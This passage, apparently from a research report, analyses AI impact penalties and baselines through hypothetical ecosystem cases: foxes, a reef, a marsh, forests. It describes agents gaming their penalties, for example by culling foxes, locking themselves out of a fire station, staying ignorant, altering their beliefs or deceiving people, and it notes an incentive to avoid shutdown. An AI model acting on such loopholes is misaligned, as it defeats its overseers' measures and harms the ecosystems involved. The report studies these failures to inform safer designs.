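| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccinate and stop | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Vaccinate, then cull after one year | 100 | 15 | 85 |

The AI scores highest by curing the foxes, collecting its points and then killing enough of them to return the population to its default size. As in the Vase test, this depends on the deviation measure. An undiscounted measure that counted only losses would not penalize extra foxes.

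Krakovna's 2020 post on baselines proposes rewarding the agent in every state in which the task is complete. An agent that earns a point for each step with an intact vase won't put the vase back. Choosing the right reward is harder in the fox example. If the managers give the AI 15 points for each rabies-free year, it still gains from a cull, because a valley with fewer foxes can be just as free of rabies. The managers would have to think of rewarding it for live foxes as well. Lindner and colleagues point out that nobody can assign a reward to every consequence of a task.

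They have three further objections to rewarding the agent after it completes its task. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be high enough to make it ignore the harm it does by keeping the task complete. Many tasks have no single moment of completion. And an agent that is still being rewarded after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

A suffering-minimizing AI already earns its reward each year. If it found sterilizing the valley worthwhile despite a yearly penalty, it would have no reason to restock the valley, even if it could.

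Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal map of the task to decide what the agent may undo. The agent could reverse changes it had made along the way, but not the consequences of reaching its goal. In the valley, it could remove the tracks its trucks had made but would have to leave the extra foxes. Because foxes eat voles, it would also have to accept a fall in vole numbers, whether or not the managers wanted one.

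### Damage that becomes the default

Krakovna's post describes a trade-off between penalizing an agent for delayed effects and not giving it a reason to reverse its task. The stepwise baseline prevents this reversal by removing every incentive to undo anything, including harm the agent has set in motion.

For example, suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it plans to close the door behind it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, suppose a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and will then run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, and from then on hitting the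 pedestrian is the default outcome.

Suppose the AI in the valley has to open a sluice to bring its machinery across a stream. If the sluice stays open, the frogs' pond will dry up in five years. At a yearly discount of 0.99, the AI receives a penalty of about 0.48 for the frogs when it opens the sluice. Closing it afterwards would save them but wouldn't cancel the penalty. If the penalty counted any change, the AI would even be penalized a second time for preventing the extinction. With the inaction baseline, the AI would compare the drying pond with a full one and have a reason to close the sluice.

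The problem is worse when the AI didn't foresee the damage. Suppose its vaccine baits turn out to harm crows, and the crow population begins a slow decline. The AI received no penalty for this because its original forecast didn't include the decline. By the time it discovers the mistake, the decline is part of the default, so it has no incentive to reverse it. An inaction baseline would still penalize the AI for the missing crows, provided it could work out how many there would have been without the baits. That becomes harder each decade, because the AI has to estimate what the valley would be like if it had never managed it.

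Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers use inaction from the beginning of the task as the baseline, to handle delayed effects reliably. Tong and colleagues still chose the stepwise baseline in 2025 because it doesn't penalize one action repeatedly and gives no penalty for doing nothing.

As a compromise, the post also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. An AI rewarded once for curing the foxes would then have no reason to cull them, but it would still have a reason to close a sluice it had opened while working toward that reward. This works only if rewards are rare. A suffering-minimizing AI receives some reward every year, so its baseline would restart every year and differ little from the stepwise one.

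Another suggestion in the post is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing. This resembles an environmental impact assessment, in which a developer describes the whole project before work begins. A plan that closed the sluice would incur a smaller penalty than one that left it open. The AI would need a model good enough to forecast what would happen both under the plan and without it, which would be difficult for a fifty-year forest plan.

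Stuart Armstrong argued in a comment under the post that the stepwise baseline is inconsistent over time. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it would give something up now to limit its own later choices. Suppose one of AUP's auxiliary goals is to reach the valley's fire station. The AI makes 40 trips to deliver vaccine, and each trip changes how quickly it could reach the station. Each change adds a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 8. If the AI first locks itself out of the station until the campaign is over, it may receive a penalty of 1 for the lockout and none for the trips. It therefore gains by making the station unreachable, even though it never meant to go there, and the valley loses a firefighter for the season. The inaction and starting-state baselines can create the same incentive.

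### A reef with thirty years left

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected in 2018 that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C of warming and by more than 99% at 2 °C. A hypothetical reef has ten species that will all die in 30 years if nobody intervenes. The AI could save the reef by planting heat-tolerant corals now, ignore it, or poison it today.

The table applies relative reachability to these acts. It counts any change, uses a yearly discount of 0.99 for the rollouts, and rounds the penalty for losing all ten species from 0.999 to 1.

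| Act | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the reef | 0 | 0 for 30 years, then 1 every year | 0.74, once |
| Ignore it | 0 for 30 years, then 1 every year | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy it now | 1 every year | 1 every year for 30 years, then 0 | 0.26, once |

The starting-state baseline gives the AI a reason to save the reef even if its job has nothing to do with coral. The inaction baseline penalizes a rescue as soon as the reef survives past the date it would have died if the AI had done nothing, and the AI can end the penalty by killing the reef at that point. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but it penalizes a rescue nearly three times as much as destruction, because most of the forecast's weight falls after year 30. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for the rescue, but it would have the drawbacks for power-seeking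 already described.

An AI that minimizes suffering doesn't necessarily gain from the low penalty for destroying a doomed reef. If the reef contains 100 units of suffering a year, destroying it early prevents about 2,600 units in total, compared with 10,000 for a healthy reef. The benefit and the penalty are both about a quarter of what they are for a healthy reef, so a penalty weight of slightly over 10,000 would stop the AI from destroying either one.

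An AI with a different objective could gain if, for example, a harbour company rewards it for removing the reef, because the reward stays the same while the penalty falls by three-quarters. If the designer compared the forecasts at a single date, as Turner and colleagues do, and chose one 50 years away, the AI could also incur no penalty, because the reef would be dead in both forecasts by then.

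The penalty also depends on how certain the forecast is and how soon it predicts the reef will die, so whoever supplies the forecast has a good deal of control over the penalty. Thirty years might be long enough for people to cool the planet or breed hardier corals. If the AI gives the reef a 20% chance of surviving without its help, the penalty for destroying it rises from 0.26 to 0.41. If a more pessimistic forecast gives the reef only five years, the penalty falls to 0.05.

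### What doing nothing means

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a farmer will clear a forest this year if the AI doesn't. The AI's expected penalty for clearing it first is about a tenth of the usual amount, because the forest would probably have been cleared anyway. An AI rewarded for clearing land would still receive its full reward.

Armstrong has described a stronger version in which two AIs have the same task and each will take over if the other fails. Each concludes that doing nothing would make no difference, because the other would do the work. If a ministry gave two such AIs the job of clearing a forest, they could clear it together while each measured its impact as zero. A rollout could penalize an AI that built its own backup to lower its measured impact, but it wouldn't help if the ministry had installed both AIs as a routine precaution.

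People can serve as the backup too. Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction as the AI never successfully starting. They imagine sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, so that the AI can compare the worlds with and without the signal. But they note that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. The forest in the baseline, which is meant to be free of the AI, would then face the same AI with the same plans a little later.

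Armstrong and Levinstein also show how designers could use such ignorance of other AIs. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Each tries to keep its impact low while assuming that the other is switched off, which would make the laser miss. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits, but neither has a reason to do anything else with a high impact. Two AIs could perhaps each supply half of a design for a reef rescue in the same way. They couldn't use this method to work on the reef itself, because it fails once the AIs can observe each other.

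Doing nothing is also ambiguous when the AI already runs the ecosystem. Lindner and colleagues observe that an AI driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. They add that measuring inaction from the start doesn't help if the AI took over a moving car. The same problem could arise if an AI took over the pumps that supply a marsh where eight of the ten species would die without the water.

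| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Default outcome | Penalty for stopping the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| The AI takes no action | Eight species die | 0 |
| People never installed the AI and kept running the pumps | All ten survive | 0.996 |
| The AI follows the old pumping schedule | All ten survive | 0.996 |

On the first definition, a suffering-minimizing AI could eliminate most of the marsh's animals without penalty by neglecting its job. It could also spill a herbicide that killed the same eight species, since they would have died in the default anyway. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their 2018 paper, using the example of an AI driving along a winding road. Doing nothing would always lead to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling it. They suggest making the default to follow the road, but admit that such a default is hard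 to define for tasks in general.

Turner, commenting under Krakovna's post, suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using that as the default. For the marsh, the default would be the old pumping schedule. For a forest whose managers had cleared a few hectares every year, the default would include that clearing, so the AI could continue it without penalty. A quantilizer has the same difficulty with ordinary land use.

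### Baselines in conservation

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome," in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there, so nobody notices the full decline. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) found the same pattern among fishers in the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest.

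Companies replace AI systems often, so small losses could add up if each new AI measured its impact from the state in which it found the ecosystem. Suppose each AI may let a forest shrink by 5% from that state before the penalty stops it. After ten AIs, about 40% of the forest is gone, although none of them exceeded its limit. A designer could prevent this by making every AI use the same starting date, but the choice of date determines which state of the ecosystem the penalty protects. A landowner could clear half the trees before switching on the first AI, or eradicate a valley's flies the day before so that the baseline was a valley without flies.

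Biodiversity offsets raise the same issue for the inaction baseline. A developer who destroys habitat can compensate by protecting habitat elsewhere, and earns credit for the losses that the protection is supposed to prevent. The credit therefore depends on how much habitat people assume would otherwise have disappeared. In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) found that some Australian offset rules implied losses of up to 4.2% a year. On average, the assumed rates were more than five times the recent rate of vegetation loss.

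Suppose a developer protects 100 hectares for 20 years. At an assumed loss of 4.2% a year without protection, this saves about 58 hectares, so the developer may clear 58 elsewhere. If the true rate is a fifth of that, the protection saves only about 16 hectares, and the trade destroys 42 more than it saves, even though it counts as no net loss under the assumed rate.

Bull and colleagues showed in 2014, using models that included native grassland around Melbourne, that the choice of baseline can determine whether an offset succeeds. When the baseline was a fixed point in the past, offsets were less likely to avoid a net loss if biodiversity was already declining. When it was the future expected without the development, offsets could avoid a net loss only if biodiversity was declining. Developers therefore gain from a baseline that assumes decline, and so would a company whose AI had to clear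 land. Animals and the people who want to protect them gain from a more hopeful forecast. An independent body could set the forecast, which would at least prevent those who profit from the clearance from setting it themselves.

Krakovna would object to treating a baseline as a judgment of what should happen. When a commenter on the 2020 post suggested that a penalty should depend on whether the default is good or bad, she replied that the baseline represents "what happens by default" and serves to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. If someone dies while an AI sits unused in a box, the death isn't part of the AI's impact. To use what should happen as the baseline, people would usually have to specify it for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. The 2020 paper likewise says that a default can have bad outcomes that aren't the agent's side effects.

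This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an inaction baseline implies that the reef's death is acceptable. It separates harm the AI causes from harm it merely fails to prevent, as people often do. But it doesn't determine which default to use. The marsh's two defaults gave opposite results, and the reef's penalty varied with the forecast. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default policy to later work.

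Some researchers do use a baseline to judge outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* takes the future without the AI, including whatever people would go on to do, as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. Saving the reef could then count as a benefit instead of a deviation. To measure how bad an outcome is, the paper adds a second reference point, called *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a very simple world unrelated to anyone's preferences. One example, from the game Minecraft, is a world that contains only air. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

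V ≤ η · V_orthogonal + (1 − η) · V_baseline

At η = 0.5, the AI has eliminated at least half of the difference between the world as people would have kept it and the empty world.

The paper points out that the definition makes sense only if the baseline is better than the orthogonal world. Most people would consider it far better. But for a designer who cares only about reducing suffering, the valley without an AI scores −10,000 and an empty valley scores 0, so the formula would class leaving the valley alone as a catastrophe.

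## Whether impact can be measured without deciding which parts of nature matter

After choosing a baseline, a designer still has to decide which differences from it count. Impact penalties appeal to people partly because they seem to make this decision unnecessary, so that someone who loves frogs and someone who never thinks about them could use the same penalty. Relative reachability and AUP don't fully remove the need for it, because the penalty for emptying the valley depends on the designer's list of states or goals. Armstrong and Levinstein try to get around this problem by making the list so long that no single choice matters much.

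### Twenty billion questions

Their first measure of impact compares the world's likely states with the AI on and off. It uses a method they call *coarse-graining*, which treats two possible worlds as the same if every variable on a long list has the same value in both. The variables can be as unrelated to the AI's task as the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io.

The list can include variables that people don't care about, such as facts about Jupiter's moon Io. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. If the list is long enough, an AI looking for a loophole would have to satisfy a huge number of constraints at once. People don't need to measure the variables, because the AI uses its own best estimates. But the designer has to leave out anything tied too closely to whether the AI is running, such as its electricity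 use.

A list of variables designed to detect an AI taking over the world may not detect one that wipes out the species in a single valley. Suppose ten of a billion variables are the populations of the valley's ten species, and losing a whole population counts as a change of 1. Sterilizing the valley then produces an average change of one hundred-millionth per variable. The penalty weight would have to be about 900 billion to outweigh the 9,000 units that sterilization gains over vaccination.

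Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give a version that uses the largest change instead of the average:

D = E[max_i |φ_i(s) − φ_i(b)|]

Here φ_i(s) is the value of variable *i* in the actual state *s*, and φ_i(b) is its value in the baseline. Sterilizing the valley now scores 1, however long the list is. But eradicating the parasitic fly also scores 1, because the fly's population is on the list. If the list also includes the share of foxes with rabies, a campaign that cuts it from 100% to zero scores 1 as well. So the designer still has to think about which variables belong on the list.

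### One forest on several lists

Suppose an AI replaces all the insects in a forest with plants and fungi that fill the same ecological roles, such as wind-pollinated trees and fungi that rot dead wood. In this made-up example, the forest has 10,000 tonnes of living matter and 2,000 species, of which 1,000 are insects. It has a billion insects, which weigh 20 tonnes in total, and 100,000 other animals. The AI replaces the insects with 20 tonnes of plants and fungi from 1,000 new species. For simplicity, the table ignores the birds and frogs that would starve.

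| Variable | Change |
|---|---|
| Tree cover | None |
| Total living matter | None |
| Number of species | None |
| Original species still present | Down 50% |
| Number of individual animals | Down 99.99% |
| Total suffering, if insects feel nothing | None |
| Total suffering, if an insect suffers a thousandth as much as a bird or frog | Down 91% |

A designer who lists only the first three variables would conclude that the AI had done nothing. Biomass is a particularly poor measure of changes to animals because they make up so little of it. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that plants contain about 80% of the carbon in living things, and animals less than half a percent.

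Putting every row on the list and using the largest change would protect the insects. But the designer would still have to say how much an insect suffers compared with a bird, and people disagree about that. Averaging the rows also involves value judgments, though they are less obvious. If a list has fifty measures of timber and one of beetles, timber gets fifty times the weight, perhaps only because foresters have kept better records.

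Counting species still requires judgment, because biologists don't always agree on what counts as one. In 2004, researchers used DNA to argue that a Costa Rican butterfly classified as one species was really ten, and a later reanalysis put the number between three and seven. Under relative reachability, the penalty for wiping out the same butterflies would be 0.5 if they are one species, 0.875 if they are three and 0.999 if they are ten. Naiff and Goel worry more generally that an AI that learns more about the world may start to measure impact in ways that no longer match what people mean by it.

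A poorly chosen variable can also give an AI a reason to do damage. In one of Shah and colleagues' test rooms, a toy train ran around a track, and the variables included the train's position. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting values immediately broke the train, which stopped it from moving. The relative reachability agent did not break the train, because the damage would have been irreversible. Under the first agent's penalty, an AI whose variables included the location of the valley's storks might cage them before they could migrate.

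*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) argues that impact measures suit only fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they need states that can be observed. In a forest, most insects live where nobody counts them. Coarse-graining can use the AI's estimates instead, but the penalty then depends on what the AI believes about the forest. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI could gain by altering its beliefs until it judged its impact to be low.

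### One beetle and every beetle

If a designer tries to avoid leaving anything out by listing every individual animal, the penalty eventually reaches its maximum whether the AI drops one vaccine bait or sterilizes the region. Even one bait can change which fox cubs are born, and after enough generations every fox in the valley is a different animal from the one that would have lived there. Such changes also spread to other species.

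A penalty like this can't lead the AI to favor one act over another. Suppose every act has a penalty of 1 and doing nothing has a penalty of 0. Sterilizing the valley prevents 9,500 units of suffering. The AI therefore sterilizes the valley if the penalty weight λ is below 9,500 and does nothing if λ is higher, but no value of λ leads it to vaccinate the foxes.

Counting populations instead of individuals doesn't always help, because populations can be chaotic too. Rogers, Johnson and Munch found signs of chaos in more than 30% of the 172 population records they analysed in 2022. A textbook model shows the effect. Let *x* be the number of beetles as a share of the most the valley can support, and suppose that next year's share is

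4x(1 − x)

A small difference between two such populations doubles each year on average. If the AI kills one beetle in a million, the population will be completely different from the baseline after about twenty years. From then on, the gap between the two averages 0.41. If the AI kills every beetle, the gap averages 0.50. A penalty based on this gap would be about four-fifths as large for killing one beetle in a million as for killing them all.

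Lindner and colleagues distinguish between typical actions, such as moving, and atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A penalty that prevents an AI from firing weapons does little harm, but one that prevents it from moving makes it useless. An AI working in a forest has to drive around, so a forest that is sensitive to driving is a serious problem for the penalty. The problem gets worse as the AI gets better at predicting the results of its actions. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making the AI worse at prediction, because it needs that ability to avoid doing harm.

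### Comparing probabilities

The best answer so far is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who goes on to win. They don't think this should count as high impact, since many small things could have swung the election. The measure should count only changes the AI could have predicted.

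In the beetle model, the AI never knows the starting population exactly. If its estimate could be off by even 0.1%, its forecast for thirty years ahead is practically the same whether or not it kills one beetle. Either way, there is about a 50% chance that the population will be above half its maximum. Killing one beetle therefore has a penalty of almost 0. Killing every beetle raises the chance of extinction from 0 to 1, so its penalty is 1.

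Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over every disturbance the AI doesn't cause, but in 2021 they knew of no one who had built such a measure.

The method should work fairly well for ecosystems that collapse suddenly. Fertilizer washing into a shallow lake may do little for years and then turn the water murky within a season. Suppose the lake will collapse once the total amount of fertilizer passes a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes. An AI that compared probabilities would calculate that adding 40 tonnes carries a 40% chance of collapse, and it would receive a penalty of 0.4. If it relied instead on a single best guess of 50 tonnes for the threshold, it would predict no harm.

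However, the AI can also lower its penalty by staying ignorant. Suppose a pesticide is certain to wipe out one of the valley's ten species, but the AI has no idea which. Each species' chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.9, so the largest change is 0.1. If the AI ran a trial and learned that the frogs would die out, the largest change would be 1. The AI therefore has a reason to skip the trial. Adding the total number of species to the list would fix this example, because that number is certain to fall from ten to nine, but the designer would have to think of adding it.

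Comparing probabilities would also be a problem if the AI could predict everything perfectly. Each probability would then be 0 or 1, so the comparison would be the same as comparing single histories, and killing one beetle would again count as a disaster.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring impact by how easily it could be detected later. If a nineteenth-century Londoner left no trace, that person probably had very little impact. They propose asking how much evidence someone would need from, say, fifty years in the future to tell whether the AI had ever been on. A permanently sterilized valley would be easy to detect. But if an AI poisoned a billion insects and the population recovered within ten years, there might be little left to find. Most small animals live briefly and leave no trace, so this measure would largely ignore what happened to them.

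### How much an AI has to know about what people care about

Researchers disagree about how well impact can be measured without specifying values. Naiff and Goel relate the goal of low impact to a problem posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and "do nothing else". The hope is that "do nothing else" is much easier to teach than everything people value.

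But nobody wants the AI to avoid every side effect. Curing the valley's rabies will lead to more foxes, fewer voles and less work for rabies clinics. If the cure used a self-spreading virus, the virus might also infect other species. All of these are consequences of completing the task. The obvious way to separate them is by which ones people accept, but a measure that did this would no longer be value-free.

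Physical size doesn't separate important changes from unimportant ones. Naiff and Goel quote Armstrong's example of an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace far less mass. An AI that built a road embankment in the valley might move 100,000 tonnes of soil, while all the valley's animals together might weigh 50 tonnes.

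In the 2021 AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked how steering a hurricane into a city differs from any other change in the weather, except that people care about it. Krakovna replied that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values.

Krakovna would still like to put as few values as possible into an impact measure. Commenting on her post about baselines, Armstrong argued that a measure needs more "semantic structure", or information about what things are and why they matter, to recognize that a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that hitting the pedestrian removes more options, so a measure that counts options already distinguishes the two cases. Koen Holtman then asked about an AI that has to drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. Krakovna agreed that a measure probably needs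 some semantic structure.

Measuring impact by counting options protects pedestrians better than it protects wildlife. In the species model, eliminating the frogs removes as many options as eliminating the fly that eats deer alive, so someone has to tell the AI which species people would miss.

In the same discussion under Vika's post, Turner expected that an impact measure would need no semantic structure to prevent an AI from seizing power, but would need it to fully prevent side effects, because people value pigeons and cats differently. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) and the posts around it explain the reasoning. They argue that an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, and that no list of facts about the world can capture this.

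TurnTrout divides impact into two parts. *Objective impact*, such as a meteor hitting the Earth, matters to almost anyone affected, whatever their goals. *Value impact* matters only to those with particular goals. A promotion has both, since the extra money is useful for almost any goal but only some people care about the new position. Losing a forest has some objective impact if people nearby depend on it for timber and clean water. The extinction of a frog species in a remote valley is almost entirely value impact, so a measure that didn't depend on values would miss it.

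A measure based on what people want causes problems when they are mistaken. In a comment on TurnTrout's 2019 post, johnswentworth gave the example of people who care about the happiness of ghosts. If the AI only has to preserve people's belief that the ghosts are happy, it can deceive them, but nobody knows how it would preserve the ghosts' actual happiness. Insects' feelings raise a similar question, although insects certainly exist and may well have feelings. An AI that only protected people's beliefs could also remove the valley's wildlife and keep showing people old footage of frogs.

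Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on which changes people care about, but think it should be easier to learn than values. People may agree that a change is big without agreeing on whether it is good. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. This distinction between size and value is probably the most useful idea in the debate for this report's central case. Tomasik and a conservationist would agree that emptying a valley of its animals is an enormous change, although Tomasik might welcome it and the conservationist would be horrified.

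Where people disagree about the size of a change, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate. The ratings below are invented.

| Act | Conservationist | Wild-animal advocate | Sheep farmer | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate the foxes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Eradicate the fly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Replace the insects | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sterilize the valley | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

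The farmer sees little difference between a forest with insects and one without, but the rule protects the insects anyway. The rule becomes less useful as more people give ratings, because eventually someone will rate vaccinating the foxes at 1. Asking a representative group and ignoring the most extreme ratings would help, but it would also weaken protection for animals that few people care about.

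### Reading preferences from the landscape

Krakovna hopes that an AI can learn much of what it needs by observing how people have arranged the world. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people must have been avoiding it, so the robot should too. An AI might similarly infer that people have avoided cutting down an old forest beside a busy town, and so leave it standing.

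How much it can infer depends on how easily people could have cleared the forest. Suppose people who cared about a forest would never clear it, while people who didn't would have a fixed chance of clearing it each year. The last column shows how many times more likely the forest is to be standing if people care about it than if they don't.

| Forest | Yearly chance of clearance if nobody cares | Years standing | Strength of the evidence that people care |
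|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a town | 2% | 50 | 2.7 times |
| Beside a town | 2% | 200 | 57 times |
| Remote | 0.01% | 200 | 1.02 times |

The forest beside the town has good protection after two centuries. The remote forest has almost none, because it would probably be standing whether or not people valued it. The AI may be more careful if it has no information about how remote the forest used to be. Shah and colleagues found that their robot stopped breaking a distant vase when it had no information about where the room's resident had started. The robot then considered routes on which the resident would have had to avoid the vase.

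The same reasoning can favour clearing an ecosystem. In another test by Shah and colleagues, a robot with no task found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that the resident wanted apples picked and began picking them. An AI that found a half-felled forest and a stack of logs could conclude that it should fell the rest. The conclusion depends on how long the AI thinks people have been at work, since two apples picked over a whole season, rather than in a few minutes, would suggest that the resident hardly cares about apples.

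An AI that learned this way would therefore tend to preserve parks, keep clearing land at the edge of farms, and learn little about whether to preserve wilderness. It would learn only what people want, because animals played no part in deciding where the farms went.

An AI that infers what people want from how they have arranged the world could also overlook things they want but never had to arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need in the air but didn't put there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that anyone wants it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. Wild insects pollinate crops, and forests keep rivers clean, without anyone's help, so an AI could miss some of the strongest reasons people have for leaving a forest alone.
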